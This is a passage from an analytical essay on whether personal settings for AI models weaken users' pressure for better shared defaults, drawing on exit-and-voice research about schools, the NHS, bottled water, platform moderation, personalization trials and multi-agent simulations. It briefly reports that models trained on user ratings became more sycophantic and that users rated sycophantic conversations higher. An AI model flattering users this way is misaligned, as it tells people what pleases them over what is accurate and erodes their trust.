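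*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, 2022) found the same among owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute, some of the 1,846 respondents first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. They became less supportive of climate policy for agriculture, especially if they worried more about climate change. If AI users behaved similarly, personalization settings would discourage some of the people most likely to campaign from doing so.

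Other experiments have found no such effect. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one with 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia, and the other with 625 members of the Australian public. Participants rated the effectiveness of lists of climate measures. In the second experiment, some lists contained only individual actions and others only government policies. Support for government policy was about the same whichever list people saw.

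The research in Iran and Australia extends a later idea from *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, a team that includes two of the researchers behind the carbon tax experiments. *Costly Distractions* argues that individual and systemic solutions compete for attention. In its five experiments, as Ghasemi and colleagues describe them, people who had read about individual solutions proposed more individual solutions themselves and held individuals more responsible for the problem. The failure to find crowding out in Iran and Australia therefore casts doubt on the claim that exposure to private remedies is enough to cause it. It is less of a challenge to the claim that people drop a costly policy when they can pick a painless one, because participants did not choose between a painless remedy and a tax, as they did in the carbon tax experiments.

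Sparkman, Attari and Weber's *Moderating spillover* (2021) reports that reflecting on one's own green behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy, and only when the policy's costs appear to fall on individuals rather than industry. Ghasemi and colleagues report that in one of the paper's tests, recalling past actions reduced support for a carbon tax, but the effect reversed when people considered how those actions fitted their values.

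AI settings differ from these cases in two ways, with opposite implications for crowding out. A carbon tax costs the people who vote for it money, whereas a better default would burden most users little or not at all. This gives users less reason to seek an alternative, which suggests weaker crowding out. But a user who turns off an assistant's flattery has solved the problem for themselves, whereas turning off the lights at home doesn't let anyone escape climate change. I therefore expect personal settings to replace public remedies more readily than energy saving does, particularly when it comes to effort.

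### Control over an imperfect algorithm

Settings might also make people more accepting of the system as a whole. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked participants to make forecasts for money, using either their own judgment or an algorithm that was usually better but made mistakes. Participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and the amount they could change made little difference. Having some control also made them more satisfied and more inclined to believe that the algorithm was better than they were.

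In that experiment, greater acceptance helped participants forecast more accurately. If an assistant's default behavior were harmful, the same tendency would be a problem. A setting could make users content with the assistant while barely changing what it does, so complaints might fall without the company having reduced the harm.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the test and compared it with giving participants a say in how the algorithm was made. Letting participants choose the algorithm's training method also made them more willing to use it, but letting them choose its inputs did not. Control over both the training method and the output worked no better than control over either one. This hints that people may accept a small say over results in place of a say over design, though each participant was deciding only for themselves.

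### Trials of personalized assistants

Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested how personalization affects chatbot users. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a control group's received no information about them. Participants with personalized chatbots rated them as much more tailored than the control group rated theirs.

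Most changes happened in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful, but personalization did not speed this up. By the end, participants were also more accepting of people sharing intimate information with chatbots or seeking friendship from them. These results bear on loyalty, because an assistant that remembered its user did not inspire more attachment over five days, though a year of shared history could have a different effect.

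Some differences between the groups did emerge. After the first session, people with personalized chatbots were less inclined to follow their advice than the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions about how to personalize may have put people off. Over the five days, people talking to it came to disclose personal details at a faster rate than the control group, without describing their conversations as more intimate. (These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests.)

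The trial is better evidence about memory features than about user settings, because the researchers assigned the personalization and participants could not choose it. Choosing how an assistant behaves may give people the sense of control that Dietvorst and colleagues found, but having it draw on their questionnaire answers may not.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared a personalized model with a good shared one. They went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier, and had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which:

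- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B
- the same model trained further on everyone's pooled ratings
- a version trained on those ratings that also learned each person's individual preferences
- a model given a written description of the person

On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated the individually trained model 5.8 points above the generic one and the pooled model, which everyone shared, 4.3 points above it. The pooled model therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain from individual training, which weakens the argument that a common standard must serve people badly because their tastes differ. Models that received only a written description scored 3.6 points below the generic model, largely because their answers were shorter.

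However, the three-quarters figure may overstate how well the pooled model did. Both trained models wrote longer answers, which people tended to prefer, and when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost more of its advantage than the individual one did. The models were also small, so written descriptions might work better with the leading assistants.

As with GPT-4o, training on ratings had the side effect of making the models more sycophantic. They scored half a point higher for sycophancy than the other models on a ten-point scale, and people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations.

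Participants also rated the acceptability of six ways of personalizing an AI. Methods that rely on users' explicit choices, such as stating preferences or rating answers, averaged 74 out of 100. Methods that infer things about users from sources such as chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. Participants in this study and the DeepMind trial were not asked whether they wanted a say in the default, or whether personalization had changed their minds about that.

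### When every user has their own agent

The experiments so far concern what users want and do. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined what happens to a group when everyone's assistant serves only its own user. In 77 simulated scenarios where AI agents had to share something scarce, it compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everybody.

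In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents competed to get their code approved before a deadline. In a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a full clinic, where fitting someone in meant moving a routine appointment. The table gives results for two Claude models. For computing and code, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

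| Setting | Model | One agent per user | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with a lead or common instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 30 | 64 | Above 64 in some groups; varies by size |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 12 | 32 | Above 32 in some groups; varies by size |
| Code approval | Opus 5 | 81 | 92 | 97 |
| Code approval | Sonnet 5 | 78 | 93 | 97 |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 71 | 84 | 95 |
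| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 65 | 74 | 92 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as a team did. The user's agent nearly always sent the request to the team, but it often had not reached the agent placing the order by the time that agent committed. Teams honored the request in 56% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, when it had arrived by then, and in 19% to 36% when it had not.

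As computing teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles Olson's prediction about people in large groups, although the agents may have done nothing for different reasons. Communication did not reliably help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and 70% with them, perhaps because shared patient notes already contained much of the information.

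The last column of the table matters most for collective governance. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues kept one agent per patient but gave every agent the same instructions, including a rule against diverting urgent patients to alternatives such as a waiting list. With these instructions, the teams did better than the single agent. Personal agents can therefore work well together if they follow suitable common rules. Some of the advantage probably came from the rules themselves, since the single agent did not receive them.

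In these simulations, the researchers decided what counted as a good outcome for the group. Real users might disagree about whose computing job matters most, and a single agent for everyone would have to favor some of them over others. The scenarios also contain no humans who could notice a bad result and object. The simulations do show that agents can each pursue a reasonable request and still leave their users worse off as a group, and that no user can fix this by adjusting their own agent.

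### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomize access to a setting and then measure both support for changing the default and effort toward changing it. Researchers could recruit people to use an assistant for a month, with a default that is mildly annoying or unhelpful, such as one that praises too much. They would divide participants into groups of 50 and assign each group to one of four conditions:

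1. Participants have the default and no settings.
2. They can turn the praise down for themselves.
3. They can change something unrelated, such as emoji.
4. They can turn the praise down, and a note tells them that this leaves the default unchanged for everyone else.

Comparing the first two conditions would show whether the setting reduces pressure for a better default. The emoji condition would show whether any menu has that effect, as the work on algorithms suggests it might. The note uses the remedy that worked in the carbon tax experiments.

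At the end of the month, participants would say whether the default should change for everyone and who should decide. They could also act, for example by writing a case for the change or giving up part of their payment to support it. If enough members of a group did so, the researchers would change the default for that whole group and let everyone use it for another week. Voice would then require effort or money and have a real chance of success, neither of which was true in the doctors' experiment.

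The analysis should compare everyone who was offered the setting with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. People who seek out a setting probably already care more about the problem, so comparing users with non-users would mix the setting's effect with that existing difference.

Such an experiment would need to be fairly large, because few people make an effort. Suppose 10% act without a setting and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7%. The standard formula for the number of people in each condition, where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, is

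n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 1,350 people per condition. But members of a group influence one another, so 50 people in one group provide less information than 50 separate people. If the correlation within groups were 0.02, the study would need roughly twice as many people, about 2,700 per condition and 10,800 in total.

A menu of settings might reduce complaints by satisfying people, or it might increase them by teaching people that somebody chose the assistant's behavior and that it could be different. An AI company could easily test part of this the next time it launches a setting, by giving it to a random half of users first and comparing how many in each half complain about the default.

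## What parents, patients and water users do when they can leave

Parents can move a child to another school, patients can pay for private treatment, and households can buy bottled water. People have been leaving public services in these ways for decades, with their money and their children's education at stake. The experiments could not reproduce those stakes. But people were not randomly assigned to leave, so most of this evidence can't fully separate the effect of leaving from their reasons for leaving.

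### Complaints about one child and about the whole school

The finding closest to the question about AI comes from American schools. Researchers used a nationally representative sample of parents and students to compare places where families have many schools to choose from with places where they have far fewer. Where there were more schools of a particular type, more parents moved their children to them. Parents with more options also made less use of collective voice about the school as a whole, but no less use of individual voice about their own child's education.

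If AI users behaved the same way, a company would keep hearing from many users about their own problems, but the pressure to change the default would fade.

In theory, though, AI settings should reduce private complaints first, because users can fix their own problems by changing a setting instead of complaining. Changing schools doesn't replace private complaints in this way. A mother who moves her son to a school with a better reputation still has to talk to his new teacher about his reading, but she no longer has a reason to fight for the old school's library. AI settings could reduce both private and collective complaints.

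Places with many schools are also more likely to be cities, where parents may move more often and know fewer other parents. Either could reduce collective action even without school choice. The experiment about doctors in *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* assigned choice at random and found no such effect, but its respondents only imagined complaining.

Other research, on how much parents take part in school life, seems at first more favorable to school choice. Education Week (2007) reported on a paper by Jack Buckley of the National Center for Education Statistics, who compared parents' attendance at meetings, volunteering and fundraising across four types of school. Parents participated more in public schools they had chosen than in public schools to which their children had been assigned, and they participated least in private religious schools.

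Parents who choose a school may already be more likely to volunteer. Cox and Witko (2008), in *School Choice and the Creation of Social Capital Reexamined*, accounted for this by following the same parents from before they chose a school until afterward. Choosing did not make them more likely to take part in school activities, although some features of the schools seemed to encourage it. Dester (2017), in *Exit, Voice and Difference*, describes the findings on market systems and parents' involvement as mixed.

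Taking part is a poor measure of voice. A father who runs a stall at the school fair is helping the school, but he may not want to change it. Someone who rates an assistant's answers or shares useful prompts online is also contributing, and a company could easily mistake this for having a say in how the assistant behaves.

### Nine families and a lottery

Families in Washington, D.C., can apply through a lottery for places in public schools and in charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Bryan Mann and Annah Rogers interviewed nine White parents there about how they chose schools. The families lived in some of the city's most rapidly gentrifying neighborhoods, according to *Disloyalty Is the Norm* (2024), a National Education Policy Center newsletter. Some entered the lottery every year, even when their child had no particular reason to move, in case a place came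 up at an elementary school that fed into a sought-after middle school. They studied past admissions data to see where they had a chance. Parents also described tactics such as renting an apartment inside a school's boundary and having mail sent there.

Mann and Rogers wrote that even the most committed parents "did not spend time advocating to support neighborhood schools". They explain that "choice undermines voice", and they blame the system, since parents were doing what it encouraged them to do. In *Study shows families making choices that perpetuate segregation in city*, a University of Kansas news release (Krings, 2023), Mann adds that children in Washington were competing for places, although school choice is supposed to make schools compete for children. A popular school with a long waiting list is under little pressure from one disappointed family.

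These parents still exercised some voice. Some who worried about other people's children argued for a better choice system, and NEPC mentions political battles over school boundaries. The lottery seems to have shifted parents' demands from improving a school to improving their chances of getting into a different one.

Nine interviews can show how this happens but not how often. All nine parents were White, had recently moved to the city, and were part of a broader study of 20 parents. Mann and Rogers had no comparison group of similar parents in a city without a lottery. Without a lottery, the nine might have joined the parents' association at the local school or moved to the suburbs.

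*Exit & Voice* (Coffin and Sayin Taylor, 2021), a report from the D.C. Policy Center, a think tank, describes a survey of parents who used Washington's public schools and parents who had left the city or chosen private schools. About half of those who left had moved out before their children started school, so they never had the chance to complain as parents of pupils. Many did not leave because of bad schools, since 53% of leavers viewed the city's public schools positively, compared with 69% of parents who used them.

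Coffin and Sayin Taylor also note that officials hear frequently from parents who stay but rarely learn why the others left. Over 40% of children born in the city leave its public school system before high school, so officials are missing the views of a large group. Asked in the survey what would have had to change for them to stay, 40% of leavers mentioned school quality and 37% mentioned affordable housing. A school board could do something about school quality but very little about housing, and it could not have distinguished the two reasons from enrollment figures alone.

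An AI company could do the same with people who change a setting, who would be much easier to reach than families in Maryland. It could ask a sample of them whether they disliked the default or just had unusual tastes.

### Campaigning for the exit itself

School choice has expanded fast in the United States. Arnett and McShane (2026), in *We Know Parents Are Switching Schools. Now We Know Why*, count 18 states with near-universal programs that help families pay for private schooling. In their October 2025 survey of 2,110 parents for EdChoice, which promotes school choice, most parents who switched schools stayed in their local district. The most common switch was from one public school to another in the same district, which is internal exit.

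Switching schools is also a big step, even for parents who have the option. Of the parents who had switched, 26% did so mainly to escape a crisis, such as a child being bullied or falling behind. Among those who were thinking about switching but had not, only 17% gave that as their main motive, and 53% mainly wanted a school that would do more for their child's overall development. Parents on low incomes more often mentioned tuition and fees as an obstacle, while those on high incomes more often said that friends and family preferred the current school. So even when exit options are generous, many unhappy people stay, and they could in principle use voice instead.

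Some parents who left their district schools gave "school not listening" as a reason. Some of them had presumably complained first and left when they were ignored, so for them leaving did not replace complaining. The survey did not measure how much parents campaigned for better schools, so it can't show whether the expansion has made them campaign less.

People who use an exit will campaign for the exit itself. *Seeds of Support* (2026), a Florida working paper, starts from the idea of policy feedback, which holds that a policy creates a group of people with a reason to defend it. It surveyed 1,447 American adults in September 2025 about expanding publicly funded school choice. Support was 58% among people whose families had never used an alternative such as a charter school, a voucher or homeschooling, 75% among those who had used one, and 82% among those who had used two or more. The differences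 persisted after the researchers controlled for income, party and other characteristics.

Satisfaction appeared to matter even more than use. About 80% of satisfied users wanted expansion, compared with roughly a third of dissatisfied ones. For education savings accounts, which give parents public money to spend on schooling, the difference between users and non-users was not statistically clear, probably because fewer than 5% of respondents had used one. The survey can't show whether use led to support, since people who already favor school choice are more likely to use it.

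A survey of parents in Milwaukee, which introduced the first modern urban voucher program in 1990, found similar results. Voucher parents were more likely than public school parents to say that their experience had taught them how government works, and they reported becoming more politically active as a result. Most still wanted more spending on public schools, although there was some evidence that vouchers reduced support for those schools.

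People who leave may therefore speak up as much as before, but about something else. Users who have spent months on their custom instructions have good reason to protest if a company removes those instructions, but less reason to protest about a default they never see. The company would then hear loud public demand for more settings and could easily conclude that users want choice instead of a better default, when the people who would gain most from a better default may never have opened the settings menu.

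### When each departure makes the next more attractive

Leaving can also change the decision for everybody else. Busemeyer and Iversen (2014) use this in *The politics of opting out* to explain why some rich countries fund education almost entirely through taxes while others rely heavily on private money, and why the two groups don't seem to converge. Their argument covers secondary and higher education, since primary education is overwhelmingly public in every country they studied.

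Their model works as follows:

1. A family that pays for private education still pays taxes for public education. When nearly everyone uses the public system, those taxes are high, and only a few very rich families can afford to pay twice.
2. When more families leave, the public system has fewer children to educate, so taxes fall. Some slightly less rich families can now afford to leave too.
3. Their departure lowers taxes again. It may also widen the gap in quality between private and public schools, as better-off children leave the public ones. In addition, poorer families find it harder to pay for higher education, so fewer people have qualifications and those who do can earn more. All this makes paying for education more attractive to the next family.
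4. Each family therefore has a critical mass, which is the share of other families that must have left before it makes sense for this one to follow. The critical mass is low for the rich and higher for people with less money. Some poor families will never leave, whatever everyone else does.

The table shows how many families in an invented town of 100 families would choose private education, depending on how many already have.

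| Families already using private education | Families who would then choose it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 13 |
| 30 | 22 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 73 |
| 70 | 80 |
| 80 | 80 |

The two columns match at 10, 40 and 80. The town can settle at 10 or 80, but 40 is a tipping point, where it won't stay for long. If a scandal in the public schools drives 30 families out, only 22 of them will want to remain out, and the number will drift back down to 10. If it drives 50 out, 60 will want to be out, then 73, then 80. So the same families can end up with a mostly public or a mostly private system, depending on whether they start below or above 40.

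Busemeyer and Iversen think electoral systems initially led some countries to rely more on public funding for education and others more on private funding. Under proportional representation, parties of the middle class and the poor tended to form coalitions that taxed the rich to pay for public education. In countries with winner-takes-all constituencies, such as Britain, middle-class voters more often sided with the better-off. In data from 19 countries, the public share of education spending was roughly 7 to 10 percentage points lower under winner-takes-all systems than under proportional representation.

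The model also predicts what people will vote for. Families who have left have little reason to support taxes for schools they don't use. In a mostly public system, though, even fairly rich families can't afford to leave. Some of the most demanding parents therefore vote for more spending on public schools, because that is the only way to get what they want for their own children.

To test this, Busemeyer and Iversen used a 2005–06 survey that asked 18,971 people in 20 countries whether government should spend more on education, and warned them that much more spending might require higher taxes. Support was lower where private spending was higher. Their statistical model predicts that 77% of people would want more public spending in a country where private money covers 5% of education spending, roughly as in Norway, and 63% where it covers 30%, as in the United States. When they considered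 only private spending on higher education, predicted support fell from 79% to 60%.

Richer people were somewhat more likely than poorer people to want more public spending where private spending in their country was close to zero, but less likely where it exceeded about 20%. It is hard to think of another explanation that would predict this reversal, so the reversal is stronger evidence for the model than the overall difference between countries.

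But the survey covers a single period, and public attitudes also shape how much governments spend. Norwegians' support for public education might be a result of having few private alternatives, or the reason they have so few. In Busemeyer and Iversen's model both are true, and they acknowledge that their data can't separate the two. The comparison also includes only 20 countries, which differ in many other ways. Among the 6,690 respondents with children at home, the link between private spending and lower support was not statistically significant, although the pattern by income persisted.

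### Which voices leave

Hirschman worried that the parents who cared most about quality would be the first to leave a declining school. Magness's *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario* examines what happens when the parents most eager to leave are the ones harming the school.

In the spring of 1959, courts had ordered the schools in Charlottesville, Virginia, to desegregate, and the state was debating grants that would help parents pay private tuition. John S. Battle Jr., the school system's attorney and a segregationist, spoke against the grants at a meeting of parents and teachers. He urged white parents to keep their children in the public schools because a Black child might take any desk that a white child left. He also wanted to limit elementary classes to 30 pupils and draw boundaries around white neighborhoods, so that schools full of white children would have little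 room for anyone else.

Those parents used their voice by attending meetings and voting for school board candidates who promised to resist integration. Magness argues that if they had taken the grants and left, the public schools would have lost their most determined opponents of integration and everyone else would have been better off.

This is a scenario based on a historical episode, and Magness doesn't measure what happened to the schools that segregationists left. He also accepts that segregation would have continued in the private academies where these parents sent their children, as it did in Virginia for a decade or more. The example still shows that a school doesn't necessarily lose a benefit when it loses parents' complaints, because the effect depends on what the parents were asking for.

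Something similar could happen with an AI default that protects third parties. Suppose an assistant declines by default to write cruel jokes about a user's colleagues, and the loudest complaints come from people who want the jokes. Letting those users turn the default off might stop them from campaigning to loosen it for everyone. But they would also get the jokes, so their colleagues would be no better protected from those users than Black families were from the private academies.

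A broader fear is that leaving public schools weakens democratic habits in general. Corey DeAngelis and Patrick Wolf looked for this effect in Milwaukee by matching voucher students with similar public school students and checking whether they voted as adults. They report in Education Next's *Educational Freedom Isn’t a Threat to Democracy* that voucher students were no more or less likely to vote in the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections, by which time they were between 19 and 26. An experiment with private school scholarships in New York also found no effect on voting.

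These results are evidence against a general civic decline, but they concern pupils, not the parents who chose to leave, and national elections, where schools are one issue among many. A parent who leaves could still vote in every presidential election but stop attending school board meetings.

The Milwaukee research also shows the risk of relying on what people say they will do. In an earlier study that used data from the same evaluation, voucher students were 11 percentage points more likely than public school students to say they would vote, but when the elections came, there was no difference in turnout. DeAngelis and Wolf suggest that the students may have learned what answer people expected of them, or that a real effect wore off. Either possibility should lower confidence in voucher parents' reports that they became more politically active.

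### Patients who would go private if they could

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is free for most purposes, and patients who dislike it can pay for private treatment if they have the money. Keith Dowding and Peter John used an online panel of about 4,000 people to study what people do when they are dissatisfied with this and other public services. According to the archive entry for their data, *Exit and voice as a means of enhancing service delivery*, they set out to test the prediction that more opportunities for exit would reduce the quality of local participation.

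*Voice and choice in health care in England* (Dowding and John, 2011) reports that, across five years of the survey, people who were unhappy with the NHS were more likely both to complain about their own case and to plan to go private. People who could not go private were also likely to complain. The first finding suggests that exit and voice are not simple substitutes, since dissatisfaction drives both. If annoyed AI users both change their settings and write to the company, a simple comparison will make it look as though changing settings encourages complaint.

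Some of these relationships were modest in the first year's data. The correlation between satisfaction with services and the number of complaints was −0.25, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Satisfaction accounted for about 6% of the variation in complaints. The correlations between lacking confidence in NHS treatment and paying for private treatment were close to zero, at 0.03 to 0.06.

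To find out who was locked in, Dowding and John asked people whether they would buy private health insurance if their income rose by £1,000 a year. They assumed that those who said yes wanted a private alternative they could not currently afford. These people were more likely to have complained about public services. In a statistical model covering 3,500 people, the chance of complaining was slightly higher with each step on the five-point scale of willingness to buy insurance, with a difference of at most about 7 percentage points between the two ends.

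Even this small effect may not come from being locked in. People who would spend a raise on private insurance probably think less of the NHS than people who would spend it on a holiday, and that alone would give them more to complain about. The model controlled for people's satisfaction with their local council but not with the NHS.

The equivalent question about schools was whether parents would use private schools if they had an extra £20,000 a year. In a simple comparison, these locked-in parents had complained slightly more than the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant and disappeared once the model allowed for other differences. About 37% of locked-in parents and 38% of the others had taken part in at least one collective activity, such as a petition or a protest, but 14% of locked-in parents had taken part in at least two, compared with 11% of the others.

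The British and American studies differ on which kind of voice is weaker when people can leave. In Britain, being locked in was associated mainly with more individual complaints. In the United States, having more schools to choose from was associated with less collective voice but no less individual voice. This may be because the American researchers counted the options near people's homes, while Dowding and John asked people to imagine having more money.

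Using private schools or private health care made no difference to whether people voted, much as in Milwaukee, but planning to move house did. Among people who were very likely to move, 63% had voted in local elections, compared with 81% of those who were very unlikely to. The relationship held after Dowding and John allowed for age, income and education. People who expect to leave an area have less reason to care who runs it, whereas patients with private insurance still live there and pay for the NHS.

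An AI user who changes a setting is more like the patient than the person who moves away. On this evidence, personalization is unlikely to stop people from voting for politicians who promise to regulate AI, though it might stop them from deciding their vote based on AI.

Simmons (2012), in *Book Review*, praised Dowding and John's book on the five-year panel as the first thorough empirical study of Hirschman's ideas about public services, but noted that some readers might question how much Dowding and John infer from differences that are small in places. That reservation seems fair. The panel gives some support to the idea that people complain more when they can't leave, but it does not suggest that being able to leave is a major reason most people stay quiet.

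### Bottled water and distrust

Bottled water is the closest of these exits to an AI setting, since a household that buys it usually keeps paying its water bill. In *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007), the sociologist Andrew Szasz argued that people who buy bottled water or organic food to protect themselves from pollution feel safer than they are, and that this weakens their demand for public measures that would protect everyone.

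American data fit the pattern. *Speaking Up or Opting Out*, a chapter of *The Profits of Distrust* (Teodoro, Zuhlke and Switzer, 2022), reports that people who drink bottled water are less likely to take part in politics and that voting rates fall as bottled water consumption rises. It also reports that people who lack "moral trust" in government are more likely to drink bottled water.

The second finding makes it harder to read the first as support for Szasz's argument that buying water makes people less politically active. Distrust of government could lead people both to buy bottled water and to stay home on election day. People who buy bottled water would then vote less even if neither behavior affected the other.

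An invented example with 1,000 people shows how large the resulting gap could be. Half of them trust the government, and of these 20% drink bottled water and 70% vote. Of the half who distrust it, 60% drink bottled water and 50% vote. Within each half, bottled and tap water drinkers vote at the same rate. There are then 400 bottled water drinkers, of whom 220 vote, and 600 tap water drinkers, of whom 380 vote. Turnout is 55% among bottled water drinkers and 63% among tap water drinkers, even though switching to bottled water doesn't change whether anyone votes.

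Teodoro and colleagues describe exit as having "downstream political effects", which suggests that buying bottled water itself affects political participation. They also write that people who don't trust government with basic services have little reason to take part in public life, which makes distrust the cause of both buying water and not participating. The correlation between bottled water and voting fits either explanation, or a mix of the two. To separate them, researchers would need to compare people who trust government equally but buy different amounts of water, for example because a shop near some of them cut its prices.

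Distrust probably explains at least part of the pattern, given the historical evidence. Teodoro told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, that neighborhoods once subject to redlining buy more bottled water today. Under redlining, some 70 to 90 years ago, banks and federal agencies made mortgages harder to get in areas with Black residents. In Teodoro's account, people in these neighborhoods look at how government institutions have treated people like them and see no reason to trust the same institutions with their water. He considers buying bottled water a sound decision given what they believe, even when the tap water is safe.

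Bottled water costs $2 or $3 a gallon and tap water about a penny, according to Teodoro's figures. Some families who struggle to pay their bills spend $50 to $150 a month or more on bottled water. Changing an AI setting is free, so users don't need to distrust a company nearly as much before they do it. People who change settings may therefore be less alienated than people who buy bottled water, and any link between changing settings and political withdrawal should be weaker.

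The same chapter found that when tap water fails, members of ethnic and racial minorities are less likely to complain to the utility, especially if they are poor, and that the effect is particularly strong among Hispanic people. Teodoro and colleagues attribute this to a history of marginalization. Here silence comes before exit and may help cause it, since people who expect a complaint to achieve nothing have more reason to protect themselves. Similarly, AI users who believe that a company never listens might change their own settings without complaining. A researcher who compared them with users who complain could wrongly conclude that being able to change the settings had stopped them from complaining.

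Private protection doesn't always make people indifferent, as Providence, Rhode Island, shows. Its water utility had known about lead contamination since the 1990s and offered customers testing free or at low cost, but only about 5 to 12 people a month took an interest. Then the national news covered lead poisoning in the water of Flint, Michigan, a city with a similar population, and interest in testing soared. Residents could have bought bottled water before and after the news, so its availability did not prevent them from responding to a problem once they recognized it. (A request for a test is an individual response, and it doesn't tell us whether people also pressed the city to replace its pipes.)

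### What changes when the exit is a setting

State funding for public schools in the United States depends on enrollment, so public schools lose money when pupils leave for private schools, as Hart, an education researcher at Northwestern University, explains in work on school competition. That loss gives a school a reason to improve even if parents leave without complaining. An AI provider loses no money when a user changes a setting, so if settings reduce complaints as much as school choice does, they should reduce the pressure on the provider more than school choice reduces the pressure on schools.

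In other respects, changing an assistant's settings should do less damage to those who stay than leaving a school does. The pupils who stay lose a classmate, some of the school's budget and perhaps a parent who ran the meetings. When someone changes an assistant's settings, the users who keep the default lose at most that person's support in asking for a better one.

The tipping model mostly doesn't apply either. It depends on taxes falling as families leave, but an AI subscription doesn't get cheaper when other users turn down the flattery. Personalization could still have a weaker cumulative effect if users stopped complaining when they sensed that others had stopped.

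Parents in Washington also spent hours each year on the lottery, and some of those hours might otherwise have gone to a local school. Changing an AI setting takes only a minute or two, so it leaves people about as much time to campaign as they had before.

Because personalization takes little effort, it also lets far more people leave. Tuition, moving costs and a child's friendships keep many dissatisfied parents at a school, and some of them try to improve it through the school board. Almost nothing keeps users with an AI's default behavior except not knowing that they can change it. The people left with a bad default may then be mainly those who have not noticed the problem, and they are the least likely to complain about it.

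AI companies and researchers could check whether the American finding on collective voice also holds for AI users. They could sort complaints into requests for help with the user's own assistant and requests for a change for everyone, then track the number of each after a new setting appears. If users behave like parents with many schools to choose from, requests for a change for everyone will fall while requests for individual help hold steady. A company that counts only total complaints could miss that shift.

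## What online platforms show about personal controls and shared rules

Social media companies have shared decisions with their users for longer than AI companies have. When people object to a type of post, a company can remove such posts for everyone or give each user a control to hide them. Someone who uses the control stays on the platform, and the company keeps earning money from them, so platforms are a closer comparison with AI than schools or hospitals are.

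### Support for both kinds of moderation

In *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, Jhaver and Zhang (2023) surveyed 984 American adults in late 2022 about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. They asked whether platforms should remove such posts for everyone, whether platforms should let each user choose how much to filter, and which approach respondents would choose if they could have only one.

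| Type of content | Platforms should ban it | Platforms should offer personal controls | Would pick personal controls over platform-wide moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 72.8% | 69.9% | 52.4% |
| Violent content | 73.1% | 72.6% | 52.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 66.2% | 72.1% | 55.3% |

*Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of activists who face hate speech on Instagram, cites this survey as evidence that users prefer personal tools, but the survey supports that claim only weakly. With a sample of this size, a result below about 53% is hard to tell apart from an even split, so only the preference on sexual content is clear. The personal option also let users choose no filtering, so some people who picked it may have wanted no moderation at all.

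The first two columns are more informative. For hate speech, at least 43% of respondents must have supported both a ban and personal controls, because the two groups add up to 143%. Wanting a control for oneself evidently doesn't stop many people from wanting a rule for everyone. (They might still have wanted the rule more strongly if nobody had offered them the control. A single survey can't show that.)

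People who thought a type of content strongly influenced others were more likely to choose platform-wide moderation. Respondents rated this influence from 1 to 7. Each extra point was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing personal controls for hate speech and violent content, and 14% lower odds for sexual content. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing personal controls for hate speech would have a 42% chance if they rated its influence on others one point higher. Strong supporters of free speech were more likely to choose personal controls.

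This fits Hirschman's expectation that people react differently when the public interest is at stake. But people may misjudge what is at stake. On average, respondents rated the influence of hate speech on other people at 5.3 and on themselves at 3.9, though they can hardly all be harder to influence than everyone else. Jhaver and Zhang conclude that the public supports moderation partly because it overestimates these effects on others. Users of an AI assistant might similarly believe that they can handle flattery but other people can't, and no setting on their own account would address that worry.

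In a larger survey, described in the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, researchers questioned about 13,500 people in ten countries in late 2024. Respondents were divided over who should be mainly responsible for making social media safe, with 35% choosing platforms, 31% individual citizens and 30% governments. The share choosing individuals ranged from 17% in Germany to 39% in Sweden. Respondents agreed much more about the worst content, and 79% overall and 63% of Americans wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence.

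Personal controls might also change what companies do, even if they don't change public opinion. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) suggests that platforms may be more willing to leave borderline posts up once users can easily filter them. Jhaver and Zhang similarly recommend fewer site-wide bans on borderline content and better personal tools. That may be good policy, but it means a personal control could weaken a shared rule even if nobody has stopped asking for the rule.

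### Demands for a ban on Bluesky

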